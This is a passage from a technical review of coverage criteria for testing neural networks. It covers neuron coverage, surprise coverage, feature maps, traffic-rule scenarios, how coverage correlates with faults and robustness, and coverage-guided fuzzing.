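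If we apply this to h1 with c = 0.1, its activation is at most 0.1 on the tests (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so neuron coverage of the hidden layer at a raw threshold of 0.5 falls from 100% to 50%.

We can choose the factor c freely for each hidden ReLU neuron. Suppose a suite activates 600 of a network's 1,000 hidden neurons at least once. By scaling some neurons' outputs down and others' up, we can make the number covered at any positive threshold anything from 0 to 600, without changing the tests or the network's function. A raw coverage score at a positive threshold therefore depends on how the neurons are scaled as well as on the network's behaviour.

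Scaling a layer's activations to between 0 and 1 for each input cancels a factor that applies to the whole layer, but not one that applies to a single neuron. In the original alarm network, the tests (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1) each make a different hidden neuron the highest, so the scaled score is 100%. After the change to h1, the activations are (0.1, 0.4) and (0.04, 1). h2 is the highest in both tests, so coverage drops to 50%. With the original pair, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), coverage would have stayed at 100%, because each test activates only one neuron.

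The criteria differ in how they respond when we rescale a single neuron in this way and recalculate everything taken from the training data:

| Criterion | Can the score change? |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | no |
| Neuron coverage, positive threshold | yes |
| K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | no, since the ranges scale too |
| Top-k coverage | yes |
| Sign-sign coverage, on-off combinations, activation patterns | no |
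| Surprise coverage, Mahalanobis version | no, since the covariance matrix compensates |
| Surprise coverage, distance ratio | yes |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | yes |
| NLC | yes |
| Importance-driven coverage | no, apart from the effect of the small constant ε |

In the likelihood version, if the width of the bumps follows the spread of the data, shrinking one neuron's activations to a tenth of their size makes every density ten times as high. This lowers each input's surprise by log 10, or about 2.3. The inputs stay in the same order, but they fall into different buckets unless the tester also moves the bucket limits.

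A criterion can be unaffected by rescaling and still fail to measure behaviour. For example, neuron coverage at threshold 0 counts a neuron whose outgoing weight is 0, and sign-sign coverage lists the pair of that neuron and the output, even though the neuron doesn't affect the output.

Neuron coverage is easier to defend against this objection when the tester compares suites on one network. A defender can argue that nobody rescales neurons this way in practice and that the scale is fixed once training ends, although a positive threshold still favours suites that activate the neurons with larger outputs. The argument is weaker when the tester compares two networks or sets a target such as 90% for all networks.

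### What the answers hide

Activations can still be useful because a network can give the same answer for different reasons. It might recognise one ambulance by its shape and another by the lettering on its bonnet. Both answers are correct, but only the second is likely to change if mud covers the lettering. A tester who records only the answers would miss this difference.

The alarm network is a small example of this. It raises no alarm for either (−1, −1) or (1, −1), but h1 is active for the second input, so only one more neuron has to activate to raise the alarm. A tester can use the hidden activations to learn something about how the network would respond to nearby untested inputs.

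The trigger experiment also supports this reply. Coverage under the range-based criteria rose for the triggered images, and measuring it didn't require their correct labels, whereas detecting a drop in accuracy would have. In another experiment by Usman and colleagues, suites of 800 digit images contained between one and ten classes. Eleven of the 14 measures were highest for the suite with all ten. So internal variety tends to accompany variety in the answers, at least when the differences are as large as those between digits.

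Counting how often a suite covers each item can reveal differences that the coverage percentage misses. When Usman and colleagues replaced 10% of a suite with adversarial images, value-value coverage stayed at 100%, but the average number of input pairs covering each item rose from about 35,000 to 44,000.

Unusual activations are therefore worth investigating. But they don't show how many behaviours remain untested, so some researchers have based coverage criteria on the inputs or the system's visible behaviour instead.

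### Covering the input distribution

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) observes that none of the test generators it reviews checks whether the generated inputs follow the training distribution. A generator can raise neuron coverage with images that the network would never receive in use.

Input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues introduced, counts only inputs that resemble the training data. As Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023) describe it in *TEASMA*, the tester trains a variational autoencoder, a generative network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called latent features, from which it can approximately rebuild the input. The tester then divides each feature's range into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals the tests reach, without using the tested network's activations.

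Suppose the autoencoder describes a digit with six numbers and the tester divides each number's range into three intervals. There are 15 pairs of numbers with nine combinations each, so two-way coverage has 135 items. One digit covers 15 of them, so a full score needs at least nine digits. Ma and colleagues applied the same combinatorial method to neurons. Here the items describe the digit rather than the classifier's response to it, so rescaling the classifier's neurons does not change the score.

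Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared input distribution coverage with two versions of surprise coverage and with mutation scores, on seven networks and six sets of images. For each network, they used its training data to build a formula that predicts a suite's fault detection rate from the suite's score, then checked the predictions on other suites. The typical error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.18 for input distribution coverage, 0.17 for surprise coverage with the distance ratio and 0.09 for mutation scores. Input distribution coverage, which ignores the network's internals, was slightly less accurate than that version of surprise coverage. The relation between score and faults was mostly far from linear and varied widely between networks, so a score of 60% can correspond to very different fault detection rates on different networks.

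The autoencoder determines the features, so nobody has to name them. This saves work, but the autoencoder has to discard detail to compress an image, and it might discard a trigger such as a small white square in the corner. An image with the trigger would then cover the same combinations as the image without it. Alternatively, the check for typical inputs might reject the triggered image, which then wouldn't count towards coverage at all.

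### Feature maps

In *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) let people choose the features. Three of the researchers looked at 630 handwritten digits and used a five-step scale to rate the characteristics they thought mattered. They then looked for a calculation that matched the ratings for each characteristic. In the table below, agreement is the share of digits in a pilot study on which two people's ratings differed by at most one step.

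| Feature | Calculation | Agreement | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | total distance between consecutive sections | 100% | 0.90 |
| Rotation | slope of a line fitted to the digit | not measured | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |

Smoothness was dropped because people disagreed about it and no calculation matched their ratings. Rotation was kept, although its calculated values had a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings and so explain only about 18% of the variation in them.

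Any two features form a grid, or feature map, with up to 25 intervals on each side. DeepHyperion fills it as follows:

1. It places a varied set of starting inputs in the cells that match their features.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and slightly changes the input there, using the same models of digits and roads as DeepJanus.
3. It runs the network on the new input and calculates its features.
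4. If the new input's cell is empty, or holds an input that is further from causing a mistake, the new input takes the place.

The search picks cells at random, so it doesn't concentrate on the inputs already closest to failure. The finished map shows which combinations of features the tests have reached and where the network makes mistakes.

Zohdinasab and colleagues started with images of 5s and ran the search 30 times, for an hour each time. On the map of rotation and boldness, the search found an average of 7,292 misclassified images, compared with 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz, which alters pixels and is guided by neuron coverage. Many of these images must be near-copies, so the number of different cells containing a mistake is more informative. The search found mistakes in over 100 cells on every digit map, more than the other tools each time. Thin digits leaning to the left were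 especially likely to be misclassified. So were bold 5s whose lower stroke closed into a loop, though some of those may really have become 6s or 9s.

For a car steering itself in a simulator, the researchers also made a map from two features of its driving, its average position in the lane and how much its steering varied. On this map the search filled an average of 112 cells, out of at most 625, and found failures in 53, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. The map had a clear region where the car nearly always left the road. A map based only on the road's shape, using the number of turns and the sharpest bend, had no such region. Features of a system's behaviour may therefore be more informative about failures than features of its input, although this evidence comes from one car and a handful of features.

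The comparison with DeepJanus is somewhat unequal because DeepHyperion searched for the same cells that Zohdinasab and colleagues then counted. Each map also extends only from the lowest to the highest values that any of the tools reached, so a search could fill the map and still miss regions that none of the tools found.

### Scenes and driving rules

The list can also come from traffic law. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts from Virginia's driving laws, written in a formal logic that describes how a scene changes over time. Each rule has a condition, such as overtaking a bicycle, and a required response, such as keeping a safe distance. The tool lists the distinct ways the condition can come about, builds a starting scene for each and plans routes that should lead to it.

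One rule applies when the car begins to follow another vehicle too closely, meaning that the other vehicle is ahead, in the same lane and too near. Just beforehand, at least one of these three conditions must be false, which can happen in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways, but only four are physically possible. The strictest of the study's three scores is the share of such feasible configurations that the simulations reach. Another score, modelled on MC/DC, counts cases in which exactly one of the three conditions changes.

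Saha and colleagues ran four simulations per configuration with each of two driving networks. Their tool reached 12 of the 15 feasible configurations with both networks. The best alternative, random traffic with ten times as many vehicles, reached 5. A language model that wrote scenes from descriptions of the rules reached 1 or 2, partly because most of its programs didn't run.

Of the three missing configurations, one required two vehicles to arrive at a junction within the same twentieth of a second. Another required the car to overtake in the opposite lane, but both driving networks stayed behind the slower vehicle. A tester can read such a configuration and work out why no simulation reached it, and can rule out impossible ones in advance, but can do neither with an uncovered pair of neurons.

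The score rises when a rule begins to apply, whether or not the car obeys it, so it measures the situations the car encounters and not how it responds. All the simulations also took place in one town at noon in clear weather, so the 80% would be the same even if both networks failed whenever it rained.

The user also decides how many vehicles, bicycles and other objects a scene may contain. For a condition with three spatial relations, one other vehicle gives 2³ = 8 candidate arrangements and two others give 4³ = 64, before the tool removes contradictions and duplicates. The same simulations could therefore score much lower if the user allows a second vehicle.

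### Lists that miss part of the traffic

Researchers can measure how much a hand-made list of traffic patterns misses. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) defined 18 common patterns with two to five road users, such as a car cutting in or a row of vehicles at a junction, in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*. They represented each traffic scene as a graph, with road users as nodes and relations such as "following" as links. They then searched for the patterns in 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from a simulator. The patterns covered 62% of the nodes, so a test suite that included all 18 could still leave out what the other 38% of road users were doing.

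The patterns did expose gaps in the simulated data. A vehicle pulling out from behind another at a junction appeared in 8.2% of real scenes but only 0.3% of simulated ones. Even when both datasets contained a pattern, the simulated data sometimes lacked part of the pattern's range, a gap that would have been missed by recording only whether the pattern occurred. For example, when one vehicle followed another with a third alongside, the third often travelled at 12 to 15 metres per second on real roads but rarely did in the simulator.

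Sensor readings can replace the list of named patterns. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) combines a vehicle's sensor readings with a calculation of where it could physically go next. This excludes a wall behind a fast-moving car but includes a pedestrian ahead. The method then simplifies the shape of the remaining free space and counts how many different shapes the tests produce. In a study of two vehicles on two simulators, this count had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found. Testers don't have to name patterns such as a cut-in, but they still have to choose how coarse the simplified shapes are. The method also counts two scenes as the same if they leave the same free space, even if the obstacle is a child in one and a cardboard box in the other.

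### Complete with respect to what?

For all these measures, the total used to calculate the percentage depends on which dimensions someone chose. Suppose 600 tests fill 600 of the 625 cells in a map of boldness and rotation, for a score of 96%. If the tester adds discontinuity as a third dimension with 25 intervals, the map has 15,625 cells and the same tests can fill at most 3.8% of them. Both scores are correct, but they measure coverage of different maps, and the tests are equally good in both cases.

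The digit features that people chose don't record whether an image contains the hidden trigger, a white square in the corner, so a tester could fill every cell of every map without ever using the trigger. Adding "square present" as a dimension would show that half the new map was empty, but someone would have to suspect a square before adding it.

Structural criteria also involve choices, such as the layer, the threshold and the number of sections, and training determines what the neurons respond to. Their advantage is that they can include things nobody thought of, as with the neuron that left its range when the square appeared. Testers can use each approach to check the other. For example, if two inputs share a cell of a feature map but produce very different activations, the map may lack a dimension that affects the network's computation. A person can then compare the two inputs and try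 to name the difference. Criteria based on learned concepts are meant to automate this step.

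## How are criteria compared, and does higher coverage find more faults?

Nobody has a complete list of a network's behaviours to check a criterion against, so researchers have to compare criteria indirectly. They have done so in five main ways:

| Comparison | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | Every suite that satisfies one criterion also satisfies another | How suites below 100% compare, and whether either finds faults |
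| Response to adversarial examples | The score rises when a suite contains them | Whether it rises because of the errors or because the images are unusual |
| Correlation with faults at a fixed suite size | High-scoring suites find more faults than equally large low-scoring ones | Whether other kinds of fault would give the same result |
| Mutants killed | High-scoring suites detect more planted defects | Whether training produces similar defects |
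| Generating tests | A search that follows the score finds more faults than the same search without it | Whether the faults matter in use |

Comparing criteria by subsumption needs no experiment, but it rarely helps when one criterion is adapted and the other is network-specific. For example, two tests might activate every neuron and so achieve full neuron coverage, but they can fill at most two of the buckets in a surprise coverage criterion with 1,000. A suite that fills every bucket may still leave a neuron inactive in a layer that isn't used to measure surprise, so neither criterion subsumes the other.

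Mutants give researchers a known set of defects, but they require a lot of computation because each mutant is another network that has to process every test. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that mutation scores predicted fault detection better than the other measures they compared, which is a reason to use the scores directly when a team has enough computing power.

### The effect of suite size

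Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, so coverage and the number of faults found can rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, each active on a random 2% of images, and gets a random 5% of images wrong, independently of which neurons are active. A larger suite would still tend to activate more of the neurons and include more images that the network gets wrong.

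| Random images in suite | Expected neuron coverage | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1 |
| 100 | 87% | 5 |
| 200 | 98% | 10 |

Pooling suites of all three sizes would produce a strong correlation between coverage and errors, due entirely to the number of images. Among suites of exactly 100 images, the correlation would be zero. The *DeepGauge* experiment has this weakness because it doubled its suites.

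Usman and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of tests for the digit classifier LeNet-5. Neuron coverage and top-k coverage reached their maximum with a tenth of the test set, while k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage rose more gradually. They think the gradual criteria may therefore be better indicators of a suite's quality. The gradual rise also makes it harder to rule out suite size as the explanation for a correlation with coverage, because a score that keeps rising as tests are added will correlate with anything else that grows with the suite.

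Researchers can remove the effect of suite size by replacing images instead of adding them, or by comparing only suites of the same size. Both methods test whether coverage adds information beyond the number of tests, but not how well it works as a rule for when to stop adding tests, since such a rule is used to choose the suite's size.

### Adversarial examples and natural errors

Usman and colleagues fixed the suite size at 1,000 digit images and replaced between 1% and 10% of each suite with adversarial examples. Ten of their 14 measures rose with the share of adversarial examples. The four that didn't were value-value coverage and neuron coverage at three of its four thresholds. When the replacement images contained the hidden trigger instead, five measures rose with their share.

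The adversarial examples came from the FGSM attack at the strongest of five settings, so the scores may have responded to the alterations rather than the errors. In the original suites, no neuron left its training range on more than one image. With 100 adversarial examples in the suite, one neuron left its range on about 69 images. Separating the two explanations would have required equally altered images that the network still classified correctly.

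*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* describes a 2019 study by Li and colleagues that examined several structural criteria and found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified images in natural test sets. According to the paper, Li and colleagues argued that adversarial examples occur throughout the regions into which these criteria divide a network's activations, while natural errors are sparse.

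If so, coverage is a poor guide to both adversarial examples and natural errors. A tester can find an adversarial example without leaving the regions already covered. A natural error may occupy a small part of one region, and a test elsewhere in the region will cover that region without revealing the error.

### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether networks with higher coverage are harder to fool. They trained 25 image classifiers, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each classifier three times, each time adding the adversarial examples from a different attack to the training data. This produced 100 networks, including the originals.

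They measured robustness with the CLEVER score and the global Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score estimates a lower limit on how much an input must change to alter the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network. The global Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes, so a lower value is better.

Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score (between −0.16 and −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Coverage correlated positively with robustness in only one case, a weak correlation between strong activation coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10.

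Dong and colleagues measured coverage on different networks with the same standard test set, so the differences in coverage came from the networks rather than the tests. Neuron coverage at a positive threshold also depends on how each network scales its activations. The result is a good reason not to treat high coverage as a sign of a robust network, but it doesn't show whether a test suite with higher coverage finds more faults in a given network.

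Their second analysis is closer to how developers would use coverage. They added each set of adversarial examples to the test set and compared the rise in coverage with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no positive correlation for any criterion, and top-k coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. Suite size varied because they used only successful attacks, and average success rates ranged from 25% to 94% depending on the attack and type of network.

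Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining may explain the result. Fixing a bug in a program leaves the rest of the program alone, but retraining changes weights throughout the network and may produce something close to a new model. The correlations also differed between types of network, and the GoogLeNet family often showed the opposite pattern to LeNet and VGG.

### Raising neuron coverage directly

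A correlation can't show what happens when a tester deliberately tries to increase coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, built this goal into two adversarial attacks, CW and PGD. Their version of CW looks for a change δ to the input x that minimises

c × L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ × Σₗ div(outₗ(x + δ), U)

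The first term rewards wrong answers. In it, h is the network, y is the correct label and c sets the term's weight. The second term keeps the change small. The third compares the activations in each layer l with a uniform distribution U, in which all neurons are equally active. A larger λ puts more weight on spreading activity across the layer, which tends to activate inactive neurons.

They used six classifiers and two steering networks, and generated 2,095 suites with different settings. Every suite began as 100 images with equal numbers from each class, so size couldn't explain the results. For each suite they measured:

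- *Errors found*, the share of altered images that the network got wrong.
- *Naturalness*, which they estimated with two standard scores for generated images. One checks whether another network recognises the images clearly and finds varied classes among them. The other compares their features with those of the original images.
- *Output impartiality*, or how evenly the network's answers are spread over the classes. If 100 images receive ten answers from each of ten classes, the score is 1. If they all receive the same answer, it is 0.

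They calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage for each property and counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Some classes activate more neurons than others. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising coverage pushed images towards those classes, which made the network's predictions less evenly spread across classes.

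The two strong correlations with errors, 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.75 at 0.5, came from the same digit network under the same attack, but at a threshold of 0 the correlation was −0.67. A tester could therefore conclude that coverage helps or hurts, depending on the threshold, which has no agreed value.

Harel-Canada and colleagues write in their abstract that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Many of the negative correlations were weak, and the averages across networks ranged from −0.38 to 0.10. Elsewhere they more carefully describe the result as a lack of correlation and say that they don't consider neuron coverage useless.

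The method also forces a trade-off between coverage and errors. The average attack success rate fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 35% at λ = 100,000. Some decline is expected when a search has a second goal, even if the newly activated neurons are just as likely to be involved in errors. But a tester who used coverage as a goal would face the same trade-off, so the warning still applies.

### Geometric diversity and fault clusters

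*Black-Box Testing* compares coverage with a measure that ignores the tested network altogether. Geometric diversity describes how different the images in a suite are from one another. The tester runs each image through VGG-16, a separate network trained on a large collection of photographs, and records its activations in a late layer as the image's features. After rescaling each feature to between 0 and 1, the tester puts the features in a matrix V with one row per image. The diversity of suite S is

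G(S) = det(V × Vᵀ)

The diversity is the squared volume of the shape that the images' feature vectors span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. If the second image instead has features (0.8, 0.6), it is more like the first, and the diversity drops to 0.36. Two images with identical features score 0.

The formula for geometric diversity resembles the determinant that Kim and colleagues suggested for NLC, but it has the opposite limitation, because it gives 0 if a suite has more images than features. Testers also have to remove duplicates before computing it, and in practice they use the logarithm because the numbers become very large.

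To count faults, the researchers grouped similar mistakes. They collected the images in the training and test sets that a network misclassified, and described each by its VGG-16 features, correct class and predicted class. They then reduced the dimensions of these descriptions and used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. They counted each group as one fault and discarded images that belonged to no group. For instance, LeNet-5 misclassified 1,215 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and they identified 85 faults.

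To check the clusters, they took each of the ten largest on two CIFAR-10 networks, added 85% of its images to the training data, and tested the retrained network on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out images averaged 67% and 69% for the two networks, compared with 28% and 30% on the other clusters. Images in the same cluster therefore seem to have related causes, although the clusters aren't fully separate.

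The main experiment used six combinations of network and dataset, with natural images only. For each combination, the researchers drew 60 random suites of each size (100, 200, 300, 400 and 1,000 images). They calculated the correlation between each score and the number of faults across the 60 suites of each size. This gave 210 correlations for the seven coverage criteria and 30 for geometric diversity.

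| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 of 30 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, distance ratio | 0 of 30 |

Coverage succeeded in 18 of 210 cases. Chance alone would produce about five successes, so there may be a slight relationship, but it is too inconsistent for a tester to rely on.

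Geometric diversity correlated with faults consistently but weakly. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the correlations were between 0.26 and 0.37, so diversity explained only about 7% to 14% of the variation in how the suites ranked by faults. With 60 suites, a correlation needs to be about 0.25 to be significant, so many of the 30 significant correlations weren't far above that threshold.

The definition of a fault may also favour geometric diversity, because the researchers used VGG-16 features both to score diversity and to form the clusters that define faults. A suite with widely spread features has a better chance of reaching many of those clusters. The researchers checked for this effect by clustering the whole test set, including correctly classified images, and found no significant positive correlation between the number of these clusters in a suite and the number of faults. This is some evidence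 against the bias, but they checked only two networks, and the diversity score and the fault clusters still rely on the same features. In preliminary experiments that used the share of wrong answers instead of the number of faults, neither diversity nor coverage had a significant correlation with it.

Random sampling makes it harder to find a correlation between coverage and anything else, because randomly chosen suites have similar coverage. In the made-up network above, most random suites of 100 images would have coverage between 80% and 94%. A tester who looked for inputs with high coverage could produce suites whose coverage differs much more.

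### Where the studies disagree

The studies disagree most clearly about whether higher coverage goes with more variety. In Usman and colleagues' experiment, most coverage measures were highest for test suites containing all ten digits. *Black-Box Testing* reports a significant positive correlation between coverage and geometric diversity in only 13 of 175 cases, and Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage often made a network's answers less varied.

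Differences in study design probably explain much of this. Usman and colleagues compared suites containing only one digit with suites containing all ten, whereas a random sample of a standard test set almost always contains every class. Coverage may distinguish a very narrow suite from a broad one but not one broad suite from another. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment, the search could also raise coverage by moving images towards classes that activate many neurons, which isn't possible when testers only select existing images.

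The studies also disagree about adversarial examples. Most of Usman and colleagues' measures rose as adversarial examples replaced ordinary images, but Harel-Canada and colleagues found no consistent relationship between neuron coverage and successful attacks. In Usman and colleagues' experiment, at least 90% of the images in each suite were unaltered. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' experiment, the attacks had altered every image, and the suites differed in how many attacks had succeeded. The different results would make sense if coverage responds more to alterations than to the errors they cause. The choice of criteria could also explain the difference, since neuron coverage was among the least responsive measures in Usman and colleagues' experiment.

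### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Even a criterion that ranks random suites badly might help a program generate new tests. A coverage-guided fuzzer works roughly as follows:

1. It starts with a queue of images that the network classifies correctly, called seeds.
2. It picks an image from the queue and alters it, for example by rotating or blurring it.
3. It runs the network on the result. If the answer is now wrong, it saves the image as a failure.
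4. If the answer is still right but coverage has risen, it adds the image to the queue so that later alterations can build on it. Otherwise it discards the image.

The approach comes from ordinary software, where an input that reaches a new branch is a useful starting point for reaching the code beyond it. The corresponding assumption for a network is that an image producing a new internal state is closer to causing an error, or at least a different error.

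DeepHunter and TensorFuzz are two of the best-known fuzzers for neural networks. They differ in how they choose the next image. DeepHunter favours images that it has seldom altered, giving image s a selection probability of

P(s) = max(1 − g(s)/γ, p_min)

where g(s) is the number of times it has altered the image, γ controls how quickly the probability falls, and p_min is a minimum. With γ = 20 and p_min = 0.1, an image has a probability of 0.75 after five alterations and 0.1 after 18 or more. TensorFuzz favours recent images instead. By default it forms a pool from the five newest images and one chosen at random from the whole queue, then picks one of the six.

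DeepHunter and TensorFuzz also measure coverage differently. DeepHunter can use neuron coverage and the *DeepGauge* criteria. TensorFuzz checks whether an image's activations are far enough from the closest activations produced by earlier images, which it finds with an approximate search to save time.

### Fuzzing against gradient attacks

In 2020 Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter with PGD, a gradient attack. They found that PGD was better at uncovering errors and at producing images that made networks more robust through retraining. When they retrained networks on DeepHunter's images, higher coverage didn't reliably lead to better networks.

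Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated and extended this work with four datasets and nine networks. They added FGSM as another gradient attack and alternated between generating tests and retraining, as developers might. Their results agreed with the earlier ones.

The gradient attacks found more errors than DeepHunter, which isn't surprising because they are designed to cause errors, while DeepHunter is designed to raise coverage. The two methods also found different errors, and retraining on images from either one didn't fix the errors found by the other. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to alterations such as rotation and blurring, which the gradient attacks don't use. But Yang and colleagues found that DeepHunter's errors remained hard to fix even when they limited it to alterations that gradient attacks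 can make, such as small changes in pixel values. A fuzzer can therefore be worth running alongside a gradient attack even though it finds fewer errors.

Another of their experiments tests the value of coverage more directly. They separated DeepHunter's images into those that had raised coverage and those that hadn't, retrained networks on each group, and found no significant difference in the networks' quality. If coverage identified especially informative images, the images that raised it should have produced better networks. However, both groups came from a queue that DeepHunter had built using coverage, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without coverage guidance.

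### Seven criteria in one fuzzer

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria in a modified version of DeepHunter: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, all three versions of surprise coverage, and latent space class dispersion, which Vekariya had helped introduce the year before. It tested each criterion with three ways of choosing the next image on four datasets, for a total of 84 configurations. Each run lasted 15,000 iterations and altered images with effects such as fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness.

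Run times varied widely. Averaged over the datasets, a run took about 128 minutes with class dispersion, 148 minutes with the likelihood version of surprise and 152 minutes with the Mahalanobis version. Neuron coverage took about 18.5 hours, and k-multisection coverage more than two days. The longest average for a single dataset was six and a half days, for k-multisection coverage on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

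These times depend on the implementation as well as the criteria. The researchers calculated surprise and dispersion from the final layer only, but measured the other criteria over the whole network. With Yuan and colleagues' faster code, neuron coverage was much quicker to calculate than surprise coverage with the distance ratio. The times suggest only that a criterion that uses one small layer can take much less time to calculate than one that tracks every neuron.

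Vekariya and colleagues measured robustness by retraining each network on the failures found with one criterion and testing it on failures found with the others. Average accuracy on these images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%. The gain ranged from 61.5 to 86.8 percentage points across datasets but differed only modestly between criteria.

Much of the gain comes from the design of the test. The starting accuracy was almost zero because the fuzzer had selected images that the network got wrong. The failures used for testing also came from the same kinds of alteration as those used for retraining, and often from the same original photographs. On CIFAR-100, one way of choosing images found failures from up to 99.4% of the available seeds, so the retrained network had probably seen altered copies of nearly every photograph behind the test images.

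Vekariya and colleagues used the standard test set to check whether retraining had harmed ordinary accuracy, and found changes of about three points or less in most cases. But the seeds came from the same test set, so the retrained networks had already learned from altered copies of many of its images. A separate set of images would have been a better check.

How the fuzzer chose images from its queue mattered more than the coverage criterion. With TensorFuzz's selection method, the fuzzer found failures from 7% of the seeds on average, and with DeepHunter's, 65%. A new method, which limits how often the fuzzer can alter descendants of the same seed, raised this to 78%. On CIFAR-100, robustness improved by an average of 84 points with the new method, about 77 with DeepHunter's and 24 with TensorFuzz's.

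### Did the guidance raise coverage?

If a fuzzer follows a criterion effectively, it should score well on that criterion. Vekariya and colleagues measured each criterion on the failures from every type of run. These are the results for neuron coverage:

| Criterion guiding the fuzzer | MNIST | House numbers | Traffic signs | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 74.6% | 76.5% | 81.8% | 63.1% |
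| K-multisection | 75.8% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 63.7% |
| Boundary | 75.8% | 79.5% | 84.2% | 65.3% |
| Surprise, likelihood | 75.8% | 80.2% | 84.8% | 65.6% |
| Surprise, distance ratio | 75.8% | 80.7% | 85.0% | 65.9% |
| Surprise, Mahalanobis | 76.7% | 76.3% | 82.3% | 62.4% |
| Class dispersion | 75.8% | 81.1% | 85.6% | 66.2% |

Runs guided by neuron coverage had the lowest or second-lowest neuron coverage on every dataset. Vekariya and colleagues see the similar scores as a benefit because a tester can raise several kinds of coverage by following one criterion that takes little computation. The scores would also be similar if the guidance made little difference and the alterations raised coverage by themselves.

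Oddly, the scores also never fall from one row to the next if the Mahalanobis row is left out. The same is true of k-multisection and strong activation coverage on all four datasets, and of boundary coverage on three. A tool would produce this pattern if it didn't clear its record of covered items between measurements, so that each score included the suites before it. The paper doesn't mention this possibility, and there may be another explanation. If the record wasn't cleared, the small differences between rows reflect the growing number of images and not the criteria.

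For surprise coverage, the fuzzer kept an image if it had higher surprise than the image it came from, whether or not another image had already filled its bucket. This pushes images towards high surprise and may leave the lower buckets empty. On three of the four datasets, runs guided by likelihood-based surprise ended with lower surprise coverage than the ordinary test set. On the house numbers, for example, coverage was 52.5% for the failures and 68.6% for the test set. The experiment therefore shows that surprise can guide a fuzzer with little computation, but not that filling surprise buckets is a good way to find failures.

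### The missing unguided run

All 84 configurations used a coverage criterion, so there is no unguided run to show how much of the 77.5-point gain came from coverage and how much from training on foggy and blurred images. Very different forms of guidance led to similar results, which makes it more plausible that the gain came from training on those images.

Coverage still guides a run that chooses images at random from the queue, because it determines which images enter the queue. Yuan and colleagues included a run without coverage in their study of NLC, but that run also lacked the limit on alterations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

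Zhang and Sui (2026), in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, report that their fuzzer found four times as many violations as a baseline in the same time. Their fuzzer processes many inputs at once and scales each change to the range allowed for that input, while the baseline handles one input at a time. Both use neuron coverage to decide what to keep, so the improvement is evidence for faster processing and better-scaled changes, not for coverage. Both can also use gradient attacks to make their changes, which could find violations without coverage.

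A fair baseline would use the same seeds, alterations, limits and number of iterations as the guided run. It would add images to the queue at the same rate, but choose them at random from those the network still classifies correctly. With the fastest criteria, a run takes roughly two hours on a single graphics card, so researchers could repeat both versions many times.

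## Do neuron criteria work on language models?

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. A language model generates text instead. It takes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Most language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. To generate an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

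### What counts as a neuron

Neurons are easy to identify in feed-forward layers, because these layers resemble the networks described earlier, but less so in attention layers. Each attention layer has several heads. Each head computes a weight for every token available to it, then combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Ren and colleagues count the heads' outputs as neurons, both before and after the layer multiplies them by a final set of weights. They leave out the intermediate numbers that determine the attention weights, but suggest that future criteria include them.

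A neuron has a separate activation for every token, and researchers combine these activations in different ways:

- Ren and colleagues average them over all the tokens in a text.
- Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, use only the last token of the prompt, because it alone has access to the whole prompt.
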